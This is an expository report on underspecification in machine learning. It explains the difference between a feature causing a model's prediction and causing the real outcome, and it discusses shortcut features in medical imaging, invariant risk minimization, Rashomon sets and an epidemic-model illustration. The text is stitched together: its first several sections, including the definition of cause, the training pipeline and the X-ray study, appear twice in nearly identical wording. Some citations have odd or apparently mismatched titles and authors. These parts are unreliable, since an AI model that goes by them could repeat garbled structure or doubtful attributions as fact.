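# Underspecification and the Problem of Saying Which Features Cause a Model's Predictions

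## What it means to say that a feature causes a prediction

Machine-learning models predict an outcome, such as a diagnosis, from features, which are properties of the input, like a patient's age or a pale patch on an X-ray. Engineers usually judge a model by how often it is right on cases it was not trained on. Two models can score equally well and still depend on different features, and the difference shows only when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and trace many failures of deployed models to it. Some of the features are proxies for unrecorded facts, such as which hospital took the X-ray. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model therefore wants to know which features cause its predictions, but "cause" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

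### Training, testing and use

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the data, the architecture (the form of the model), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error), the random seed that sets the starting values, and a validation test. The usual validation test is a held-out test, in which engineers set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's error on it afterwards. Because this data comes from the same distribution as the training data, a good score supports a promise about future cases of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues compare this promise to a contract. It covers only average performance on such data, so it does not apply under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

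An experiment on chest X-rays shows how much that can matter. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on pooled images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval (0.885) is well below 0.931.

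Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network could have followed such a rule, because the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Networks trained on data with a roughly tenfold difference in prevalence did better on the held-out test than networks trained on balanced data, but this advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. I think this is stronger evidence than the raw comparison, because only the split of pneumonia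 cases varied.

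## What it means to say that a feature causes a prediction

Machine-learning models predict an outcome, such as a diagnosis, from features, which are properties of the input like a patient's age or a pale patch on an X-ray. Engineers usually judge a model by how often it is right on new cases. Two models can score equally well and still depend on different features, and the difference shows only when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and attribute many failures of models in use to it. Some of the features stand in for unrecorded facts, such as which hospital took the X-ray. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model therefore wants to know which features cause its predictions, and "cause" has two meanings here that people easily confuse.

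### Training, testing and use

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the data, the architecture (the form of the model), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error), the random seed that sets the parameters' starting values, and a validation test. Engineers usually validate a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's error on it afterwards. Because those cases come from the same distribution as the training data, a good score is evidence that the model will perform well on average on future cases of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues compare this assurance to a contract that no longer applies under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

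In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on pooled images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of its 95% interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

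This is partly because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network could do the same, because the images contain traces of the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. They also built training sets that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. Networks trained with a roughly tenfold gap in prevalence did better than networks trained on balanced data on the held-out test, but not on the Indiana images. This is stronger evidence than the raw comparison between sites, which differ in many ways.

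The hospital is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of a feature and the outcome. It affects how the image looks through its equipment and labels, and it affects the rate of pneumonia through the patients it draws. The image's appearance and the disease are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, so the programme can look effective even if it isn't. Researchers can adjust for motivation if somebody recorded it, but often nobody did.

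### Two causal questions

Whether a feature affects a model's output is a separate question from whether it affects the outcome in the world. If a technician pasted the label that Mount Sinai prints on its films onto an X-ray from somewhere else, the network's output for pneumonia might well go up, but the patient's chance of having pneumonia would not change.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use two variables for each feature, one for the true property of the object and one for the value fed into the algorithm. The two values normally agree, but an investigator can change the input without changing the object. If the output changes, that input is a cause of the output within a technical system. The investigator can establish this without knowing how the real features influence one another.

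Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the difference exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. Let f be the model, X the feature and Y the real outcome. X is irrelevant to the model if some function g of the other features alone gives the same output as f for every possible input. X is causally irrelevant to the outcome if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x. Here do(X = x) is an intervention that sets X to x from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. The first definition involves no data or real outcome, and the second involves no model, so whether X is irrelevant in one sense does not by itself determine whether it is irrelevant in the other.

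A feature can also record a cause of the outcome without causing the prediction. Suppose heavy rain raises a river, which then floods a town. Rain is a cause of the flood, but a model that receives the river level as an input can predict the flood perfectly while ignoring the rainfall figure. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, in a causal chain like this one, the original cause adds nothing to the prediction once the intermediate variable is known. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses "variable" for the thing in the world and "feature" for the model's input. Editing the rainfall feature doesn't change this model's output, but real rain does, by raising the river. From here on, "a feature causes a prediction" means only that editing the input changes the model's output.

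In medical diagnosis, the sign is usually an effect of the disease. A lesion on a scan does not cause the illness, and neither does a label pasted onto the image, but radiologists are right to look for lesions. The problem with a spurious feature is therefore that its link with the outcome does not hold where the model will be used, not simply that it fails to cause the outcome. Finding that a model uses a feature does not show which kind of feature it is. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a variable that matters to a predictive model may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither.

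Published work still mixes these questions up. Attribution scores give each feature a share in a model's output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls reading them as causal effects a pervasive failure. Its examples from applied papers include the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which is a claim about the world. Another example, the claim that a feature caused the prediction, involves a different mistake. That claim can be true, and an investigator can check it by changing the input, but the papers infer it from a score that may measure something else.

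The question about the model is usually easier to answer than the question about the world. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) explains that the investigator already has the function f on a computer, while studying the real relation between features and outcome ordinarily requires new data. People may therefore answer the question about the model when they need to answer the one about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) describes a common procedure that sets a feature to 1 and then to 0, holds the others constant and records the change in output. In general, interpreting that change as a real-life effect requires extra assumptions about how the real variables are connected.

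### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions by the kind of information an answer needs. In Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the three kinds come with examples like these:

- Association: what does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- Intervention: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
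- Counterfactual: my headache has gone; was it the aspirin that stopped it?

The second and third kinds are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues distinguish them with an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. Your expected winnings are the same whether your policy is to say heads or tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But on this toss, saying tails would have won you $10,000.

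Knowing the answers at one level is not enough to answer questions at the next. In Pearl's example, sales records show how much people bought at each past price, but not what they will do if the shop doubles the price tomorrow, unless the circumstances of an earlier price rise recur. Pearl adds that no amount of passively observed data can settle such a question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) formalized this claim in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They proved that, for almost every possible set of causal mechanisms, the data at one level are compatible with different answers at a higher level. "Almost every" has a technical meaning that allows exceptions, but an investigator cannot assume that a particular case is one of them.

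Closing the gap requires either an experiment or an assumption. Random assignment makes people who receive a treatment comparable, on average, with those who do not, so investigators can estimate the average effect from the difference in outcomes. Without random assignment, Wang and colleagues explain, investigators have to assume that the recorded variables account for all the confounding. An unrecorded factor can make that assumption false without leaving any sign in the data.

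This is the problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions fix it to a single value. Otherwise, they leave an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on what we can do to the system as well as how long we observe it.

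A trained model allows far more of this than a patient does. No doctor can observe the same person both with and without the aspirin. A deterministic program, by contrast, will run on the same scan twice, once with a feature present and once without, and the second run answers the counterfactual question about the input directly. (For parts inside a language model Joshi and colleagues are much less hopeful, since there an investigator must first say what else stays fixed.)

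### A lesion and a marker

Suppose each scan has two features. L is 1 if the scan shows a lesion and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the scanner printed a marker in the corner and 0 otherwise. The diagnosis D is also 1 or 0. In the training data, L, M and D always agree. This could happen if a specialist clinic that saw only ill patients had a scanner that prints the marker, a screening centre that saw only healthy people had one that does not, and nobody recorded which site each scan came from.

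Now consider every model of the form

f(L, M) = wL + (1 − w)M, with w between 0 and 1.

The weight w measures how much the model depends on the lesion, and 1 − w how much it depends on the marker. In training both features equal D, so the output is wD + (1 − w)D = D. All of these models have zero error on both the training data and the held-out test.

| L | M | Model's output | Occurs in training |
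|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | w | never |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − w | never |

The model is then tested at a hospital that has both scanners and assigns patients to them by coin toss. The lesion still matches the diagnosis every time, but the marker now matches it only half the time. The model with w = 1 scores 100% and the model with w = 0 scores 50%. For values in between, we need a rule that turns a fractional output into a diagnosis. If an output above one half counts as ill, every model with w above one half scores 100% and every model with w below one half scores 50%. (At exactly one half, the model gives no verdict when the features disagree.) So even a test under distribution shift would show only whether the weight is above or below one half.

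More training data of the same kind would not help. Each new case repeats one of the first two rows of the table, and w does not appear in the output of either, so any measure that depends only on outputs for such cases is the same for every w. The weight is not identifiable from these data, and the equivalence class is the whole range from 0 to 1. Another part of the pipeline, possibly the random seed, has to determine w instead. D'Amour and colleagues call the general condition a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations of feature values have no chance of occurring in the training data. Earlier papers have used the same structure. Raskutti and colleagues discuss two identical features with a weight of one half on each, and Janzing and colleagues discuss the case in which all the weight falls on one.

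Editing the finished model's inputs quickly shows how much its output depends on L and on M. When both are 0, the output is 0. Changing only L to 1 makes the output w, and changing only M to 1 makes it 1 − w. Because the model is a weighted sum whose weights add to 1, either edit is enough to determine both weights.

Without that assumption, removing one feature at a time can mislead. A model that outputs 1 whenever at least one of the two features is present also fits the training data perfectly. If a scan has both features, the output stays at 1 when only the lesion or only the marker is removed, so someone who ran just these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. Describing such a model correctly requires all four rows of the table.

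The edits also provide no evidence about what causes the illness, since they would give the same w whether the marker was an accident of purchasing or the scanner was somehow making people ill.

### Where the disagreements begin

The two-switch example is uncontroversial, but there is disagreement about real models, including about why they come to depend on the wrong features. In the X-ray study, traces of the hospital raised the score on the held-out test, so training could be expected to favour them. In the lesion example, the marker gave the model no advantage, so a pipeline that ended up using it did so arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues point to an observable difference between these cases. Two models from the same pipeline should fail in the same way if the data favour the wrong feature. When the data don't determine which feature a model uses, models that differ only in their random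 seed can fail differently.

The other dispute is about what kind of evidence shows which features a model uses. A lesion in a real scan is a pattern spread over many pixels, and an edit that removes it may disturb something else or produce an image unlike any in the training data. Some researchers therefore rely on attribution scores. Others doubt that one model's scores are worth much when many equally good models exist, and would report on the whole set. A third group intervenes on the network's internal parts, hoping to switch features on or off there without the side effects of editing the image.

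## The view that the data reward the wrong features

The simplest explanation of why models use spurious features is that these features improve prediction in the collected data, as traces of the hospital did in the X-ray study. D'Amour and colleagues, who consider this explanation incomplete, call it the structural-conflict view. On this view, even the most accurate predictor for the training distribution has to use the spurious feature.

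A standard result in statistics shows why. Let S be the suspect feature, V the rest of the input and Y the outcome, and measure error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The best prediction is then E[Y | V, S], the average outcome among cases with the same V and S. The best prediction that ignores S is E[Y | V]. Ignoring S raises the error by the average of

(E[Y | V, S] − E[Y | V])²,

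which is above zero whenever S changes the best prediction. More data of the same kind cannot remove this penalty, and neither can a larger network.

### Omitted-variable bias

The link between S and Y often comes from something nobody recorded. In linear regression, statisticians call the result omitted-variable bias. Suppose that

Y = bX + gU + noise,

where X is a recorded feature, U is an unrecorded factor, and the noise is uncorrelated with both. The number b is the effect on Y of raising X by one unit while U stays fixed. An analyst who regresses Y on X alone will, with enough data, get the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives

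Cov(X, Y) = b Var(X) + g Cov(X, U),

because the noise contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(X) gives

slope = b + g Cov(X, U)/Var(X).

The last ratio is the average amount by which U rises for each unit of X. If b = 0, g = 2 and the ratio is 0.5, the slope on X is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, even though changing X would do nothing to Y. A bigger sample only brings the estimate closer to 1.

For prediction, the correct coefficient is 1, which reduces the squared error by Var(X) compared with a coefficient of 0. But this benefit depends on the ratio staying at 0.5. At a site where X varies as much but is unrelated to U, the same coefficient increases the error by Var(X). At one where the ratio is −0.5, it increases the error by three times Var(X).

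An omitted factor can also reverse the apparent sign of a real effect. If b = 1, g = −4 and the ratio is again 0.5, the slope is −1, so something harmful looks protective. If the analyst had recorded U and included it in the regression, the coefficient of X would have been b.

### How misleading links get into the data

The most familiar source is a confounder, such as the hospital in the X-ray study. Zech and colleagues varied the strength of this confounding while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia in training at 5%:

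| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out test | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The held-out score rises with the imbalance, as the structural-conflict view predicts. The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain, because each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.09.

Training and using a model at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different makers, and the archive stored one maker's images with the colours inverted. The investigators noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. They showed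 that the pneumonia network could have used the department to make its predictions, but did not establish whether it did.

Some of the same researchers tested whether a model actually relied on confounding variables in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018). They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images they could also predict which scanner took the picture (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). To see how much the 0.78 depended on such information, they built smaller test sets that paired each of the 207 fracture images with an image of an unfractured hip. The AUC was 0.77 with random pairing and 0.76 with matching on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on the other patient variables,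 including pain and recent falls. When they added hospital variables, such as the scanner and the department, it fell to 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing.

If the model had been detecting the fracture itself, it should still have separated broken hips from intact ones in similar patients. But Badgeley and colleagues had also made fractures hard to see, by shrinking each image to 299 × 299 pixels and summarising it in ten numbers. They ran the same test on an Australian model that Gale and colleagues had built from emergency patients, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model used an enlarged view of the hip joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. In the Australian data the other variables were also less strongly associated with fracture, and there were fewer of them to match on. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from better images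 and how much from better data. The result does fit the formula for the penalty above, since S has less to add when V shows the disease clearly.

This kind of reliance also matters to a doctor who uses the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the score with the patient's recorded details as if the two were independent evidence. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The small loss shows that the doctor counted some evidence twice.

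Selecting which cases enter a dataset can create a correlation between a feature and a label that are unrelated in the population. Suppose 1,000 people are each scanned once, 100 of them are ill, and a research scanner takes one in ten of the scans regardless of health. An archive keeps a scan if the person is ill or if the research scanner took it. The archive then holds 100 scans of ill people, 10 of them from the research scanner, and 90 scans of healthy people, all from the research scanner. Of the archived scans, 10% of those from the research scanner show illness, compared with 100% of the rest. A model trained on the archive could learn to predict health from the use of the research scanner, although the two are unrelated outside the archive.

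Researchers who assemble a dataset quickly may take data on sick and healthy people from different sources, so that every difference between the sources predicts the disease. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns about this problem in public collections of COVID-19 lung scans, especially when a model's accuracy on the internal test looks too good. It cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. A drop like this can have other causes, such as differences in how doctors labelled the scans.

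Doctors' decisions can also leave traces in the input. In the 1990s, a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, so a model that followed the rule could have sent home the people who most needed care. A held-out test would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too.

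Asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk, so this is not confounding in the strict sense. The formula for omitted-variable bias still applies, with asthma as X, intensive care as U, a positive b and a negative g. The model predicts correctly for patients who will get the usual treatment but incorrectly for patients whose treatment depends on the model.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its other models, but the researchers gave them up because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed data from 14,199 of the patients using a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, and it contained the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease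 or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Predicted risk was lower, too, for patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. Doctors probably do not order that test for people who look healthy, so a missing value partly reflects the doctor's impression.

Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues tested the ink's effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink, and gave the pictures to a neural network that could be sold in Europe as a medical device. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the 107 benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Because the researchers changed the input themselves, this is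 good evidence that ink causes the network's output to change. The evidence that the training data are responsible is weaker, since Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images may have carried ink more often but did not report a count.

If that suggestion is right, the ink was informative. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor who marks a mole may know things that the picture does not show, so the most accurate model for such data would have to use the ink. But in practice the model is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement, so the ink should not be there yet.

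The same problem arises with chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network was therefore more accurate for patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated.

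### Current medical models

Those networks are several years old, and many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, which they adapt to a particular task. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues examined ten such models for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. A foundation model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and compared how strongly cancer type and medical centre determined which images were neighbours. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, meaning that cancer type had the greater influence. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for all but one of the ten, the medical centre could be predicted from the embedding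 with 93–99% accuracy.

This establishes that the information is available, but a classifier built on an embedding need not use all of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends changing the suspect factor while keeping the clinical content the same. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, came closer to doing this with a design much like the X-ray experiment. They trained classifiers on whole microscope slides while increasing the association between diagnosis and medical centre in steps. Information about the centre affected the predictions, and the size of the effect depended on the foundation model and on the method used to combine evidence from the many small patches of a slide. The structural-conflict view explains why the centre affects predictions at all, but it does not by itself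 explain why some models are more susceptible than others when they learn from the same data.

Foundation models for chest X-rays have a related weakness. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a generator that edits X-rays to add or change a disease, and reports that many publicly available models treat signs of one disease as evidence of another. Adding edited images to the training data reduced this reliance. The structural-conflict view would predict this, since the edited images break the link between the two diseases.

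### What makes a correlation spurious

A doctor might reasonably object that one lung disease is often evidence of another. Whether a model is wrong to use that evidence depends on what "spurious" means, which researchers disagree about. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and comes from coincidence or a common cause. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly defines shortcuts as correlations that predict the target in training but have no causal relation to it.

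By that standard, many useful features are spurious. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting up the sky would not change the tides, but a model could predict them quite well from the brightness of the night. There is no reason to expect that relation to stop holding.

Bell and Wang analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found that researchers mostly judge correlations by other standards. A correlation may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm. A feature can meet some of these standards and fail others. A chest drain is a sign of pneumothorax at any hospital, so the correlation generalises, and a radiologist would notice the drain too. But a model that depends on drains may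 miss patients who have not yet been treated, which is harmful.

This report calls a link spurious if it does not hold where the model will be used, so its definition is based on generalisation. Bell and Wang also object to that standard. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so "it does not generalise" means little until someone says where the correlation should hold, and researchers rarely do. The objection is sound, but researchers can meet it by naming the use. For example, chest drains are a spurious feature for finding untreated cases but a good one for sorting an archive of old X-rays.

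### Learning only what stays constant

On this view, better optimisation on the same data will not help, so its supporters propose to change what training rewards. They collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for relations that are the same in all of them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) presents a statistical version of this approach. If the hospitals differ, but not in the mechanism that produces the outcome from its direct causes, then the distribution of the outcome given those causes is the same at every hospital. The method tests every subset of the recorded variables to see whether the distribution of the outcome given that subset is also the same everywhere, and keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. Under the method's assumptions, the variables it keeps are all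 causes, up to a chosen error rate.

That method needs a list of meaningful variables, and an image supplies only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore proposed to learn the variables as well, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM. A model has two parts here, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that turns those features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the problem, IRM chooses Φ and w to

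minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in each environment separately.

IRM's condition excludes unstable features. Suppose Y = V + 2U + noise, where V is recorded, U is not, and V is unrelated to everything else. A second recorded feature, X, has no effect on Y but is correlated with U, with a ratio Cov(X, U)/Var(X) of 0.5 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the best coefficient for X is 1 at A and 0.4 at B, while the best coefficient for V is 1 at both. A classifier that uses X therefore can't be the best at both hospitals, so IRM drops X and keeps V. This increases error on the training data, which IRM's supporters accept in exchange for a model that works elsewhere.

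The method can fail when there is a third feature. Let Z behave like X with the hospitals reversed, so that its best coefficient is 0.4 at A and 1 at B, and let X and Z be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The best coefficient for their sum, X + Z, is then (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 at hospital A and (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 at hospital B, so the sum meets IRM's condition although neither X nor Z affects Y. Using the sum also lowers the squared error by 0.98 at both hospitals, so IRM will select it over V alone. At a new hospital where X and Z are unrelated to U, using the sum raises the error by 0.98, a problem that training data from that hospital would have revealed.

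In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for linear models. Unless the training environments outnumber the spurious features, a model that uses some of those features can satisfy the condition and beat the model that uses none. This requirement is hard to meet for medical images. Zech and colleagues found that, in images from the NIH, most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital system, so there may be very many spurious features, and few studies have data from more than a handful of hospitals. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a predictor can come very close to satisfying IRM's condition in training and still behave like an ordinary model on test data that differ enough from the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows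 that the version of IRM used in practice, which replaces the condition with an approximation that is easier to compute, can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM.

Experiments have also given little support to IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed it, compared it with other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They tuned every method in the same way on DomainBed, a testbed they built from seven collections of images, each covering several environments. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. They also pointed out that engineers need data to choose a method's settings, but by assumption have none from the environment they care about.

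A defender of IRM could reply that several of these datasets require a model to recognize the same objects in photographs and in drawings. The object is visible in each picture, so there may be little conflict between scoring well in training and using the right features, and IRM would have little to correct. This is a fair point about what DomainBed measures, but IRM still lacks a broad demonstration on the kind of data it was designed for.

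More modest versions of the idea have done better. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to be invariant to one confounder named in advance, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. The model was more accurate at outside hospitals than one with standard training. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports a similar treatment of a pathology model called UNI, which lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579 and the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. That small loss could mean that the original score depended partly on the hospital, or that the treatment also removed real signs of disease. Both methods require the factor to be named in advance, so neither study shows that training can find an unknown one.

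Adding environments also does not help with a misleading relation that is the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues note that some effects of medical management, such as chest drains, may exist at every hospital. If every hospital sends its asthmatic patients to intensive care, the link between asthma and survival will be constant too, and a method that looks for constant relations will keep it. Caruana and colleagues could correct their model by hand, setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive, because the model displayed that contribution separately and they knew how hospitals treated these patients.

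## The view that the data leave the choice of features open

D'Amour and colleagues tested the structural-conflict view's prediction that models from the same pipeline share their faults. They retrained models for image recognition, medicine and language, usually changing only the random seed. The new models scored about the same on held-out data but often had different faults. They conclude that in such cases the data leave the choice of features open, and that arbitrary details of the training run, such as the order of the examples, determine which features a model uses.

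### Models with nearly equal error

Let F be the class of models that a pipeline chooses from, and let R(f) be the average error of a model f on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models whose error is close to the lowest possible. If ε is the margin that counts as close, then

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε}.

The set F* is a Rashomon set. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*, and this matters when those members behave differently on data from another distribution. Because the pipeline includes validation, an engineer can make it less underspecified by adding a test on images from a new hospital, without changing the training code.

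Models with the same average error can make different predictions on individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned language models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions, the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy.

The lesion and marker from the earlier example show what determines the size of F*. The model's output was wL + (1 − w)M, where w is the weight on the lesion. Suppose now that the two features disagree in a small share q of the training scans, and that the lesion is always right. On those scans the output misses the diagnosis by 1 − w, so the average squared error is q(1 − w)². The models within ε of the best are those with w of at least 1 − √(ε/q). For ε = 0.0005, a difference that a held-out test on a few thousand scans could easily miss, this gives:

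| Share of scans where lesion and marker disagree | Weights on the lesion in F* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.29 to 1 |
| 0.05% or less | 0 to 1 |

In the original example the two features never disagreed (q = 0), which is the lack of positivity that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The structural-conflict view depends on a penalty for ignoring either feature, and in this case that penalty is zero.

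The table also suggests that the difference between the two views is more a matter of degree than it first appears. If ignoring a spurious feature lowers accuracy by much more than ε, good models will all tend to use it. If ignoring it lowers accuracy by less than ε, models with and without the feature both pass the held-out test. More data can help if the informative combinations are rare rather than absent.

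### An epidemic and a genetic score

D'Amour and colleagues first show the problem in a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two parameters. Everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected person passes the disease to b people a day while everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. If s and i are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then

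ds/dt = −b s i

di/dt = (b s − 1/D) i.

At the start s is close to 1, so the infected share grows at a rate of b − 1/D. The early case counts determine only that difference, not b and D separately. A disease with b = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day, and one with b = 0.7 and D = 2 grows at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. If ten people in a large city are infected at the start, about 164 are infected after two weeks with either disease.

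Their peaks are very different. Let R = bD, the number of people whom one infected person infects in total at the start of the epidemic. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs). Integrating from the start, where s is about 1 and i about 0, gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. The infected share stops rising when b s = 1/D, which means s = 1/R, so the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

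The disease that lasts ten days has an R of 3, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. The disease that lasts two days has an R of 1.4 and a peak of about 4.5%. In a city of a million people, those peaks are about 300,000 and 45,000 people infected at once.

The two versions also respond differently to an intervention. If a lockdown cut b by a third, the ten-day disease would still grow, at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. The two-day disease would shrink, because its growth rate would be about 0.47 − 0.5 = −0.03 a day.

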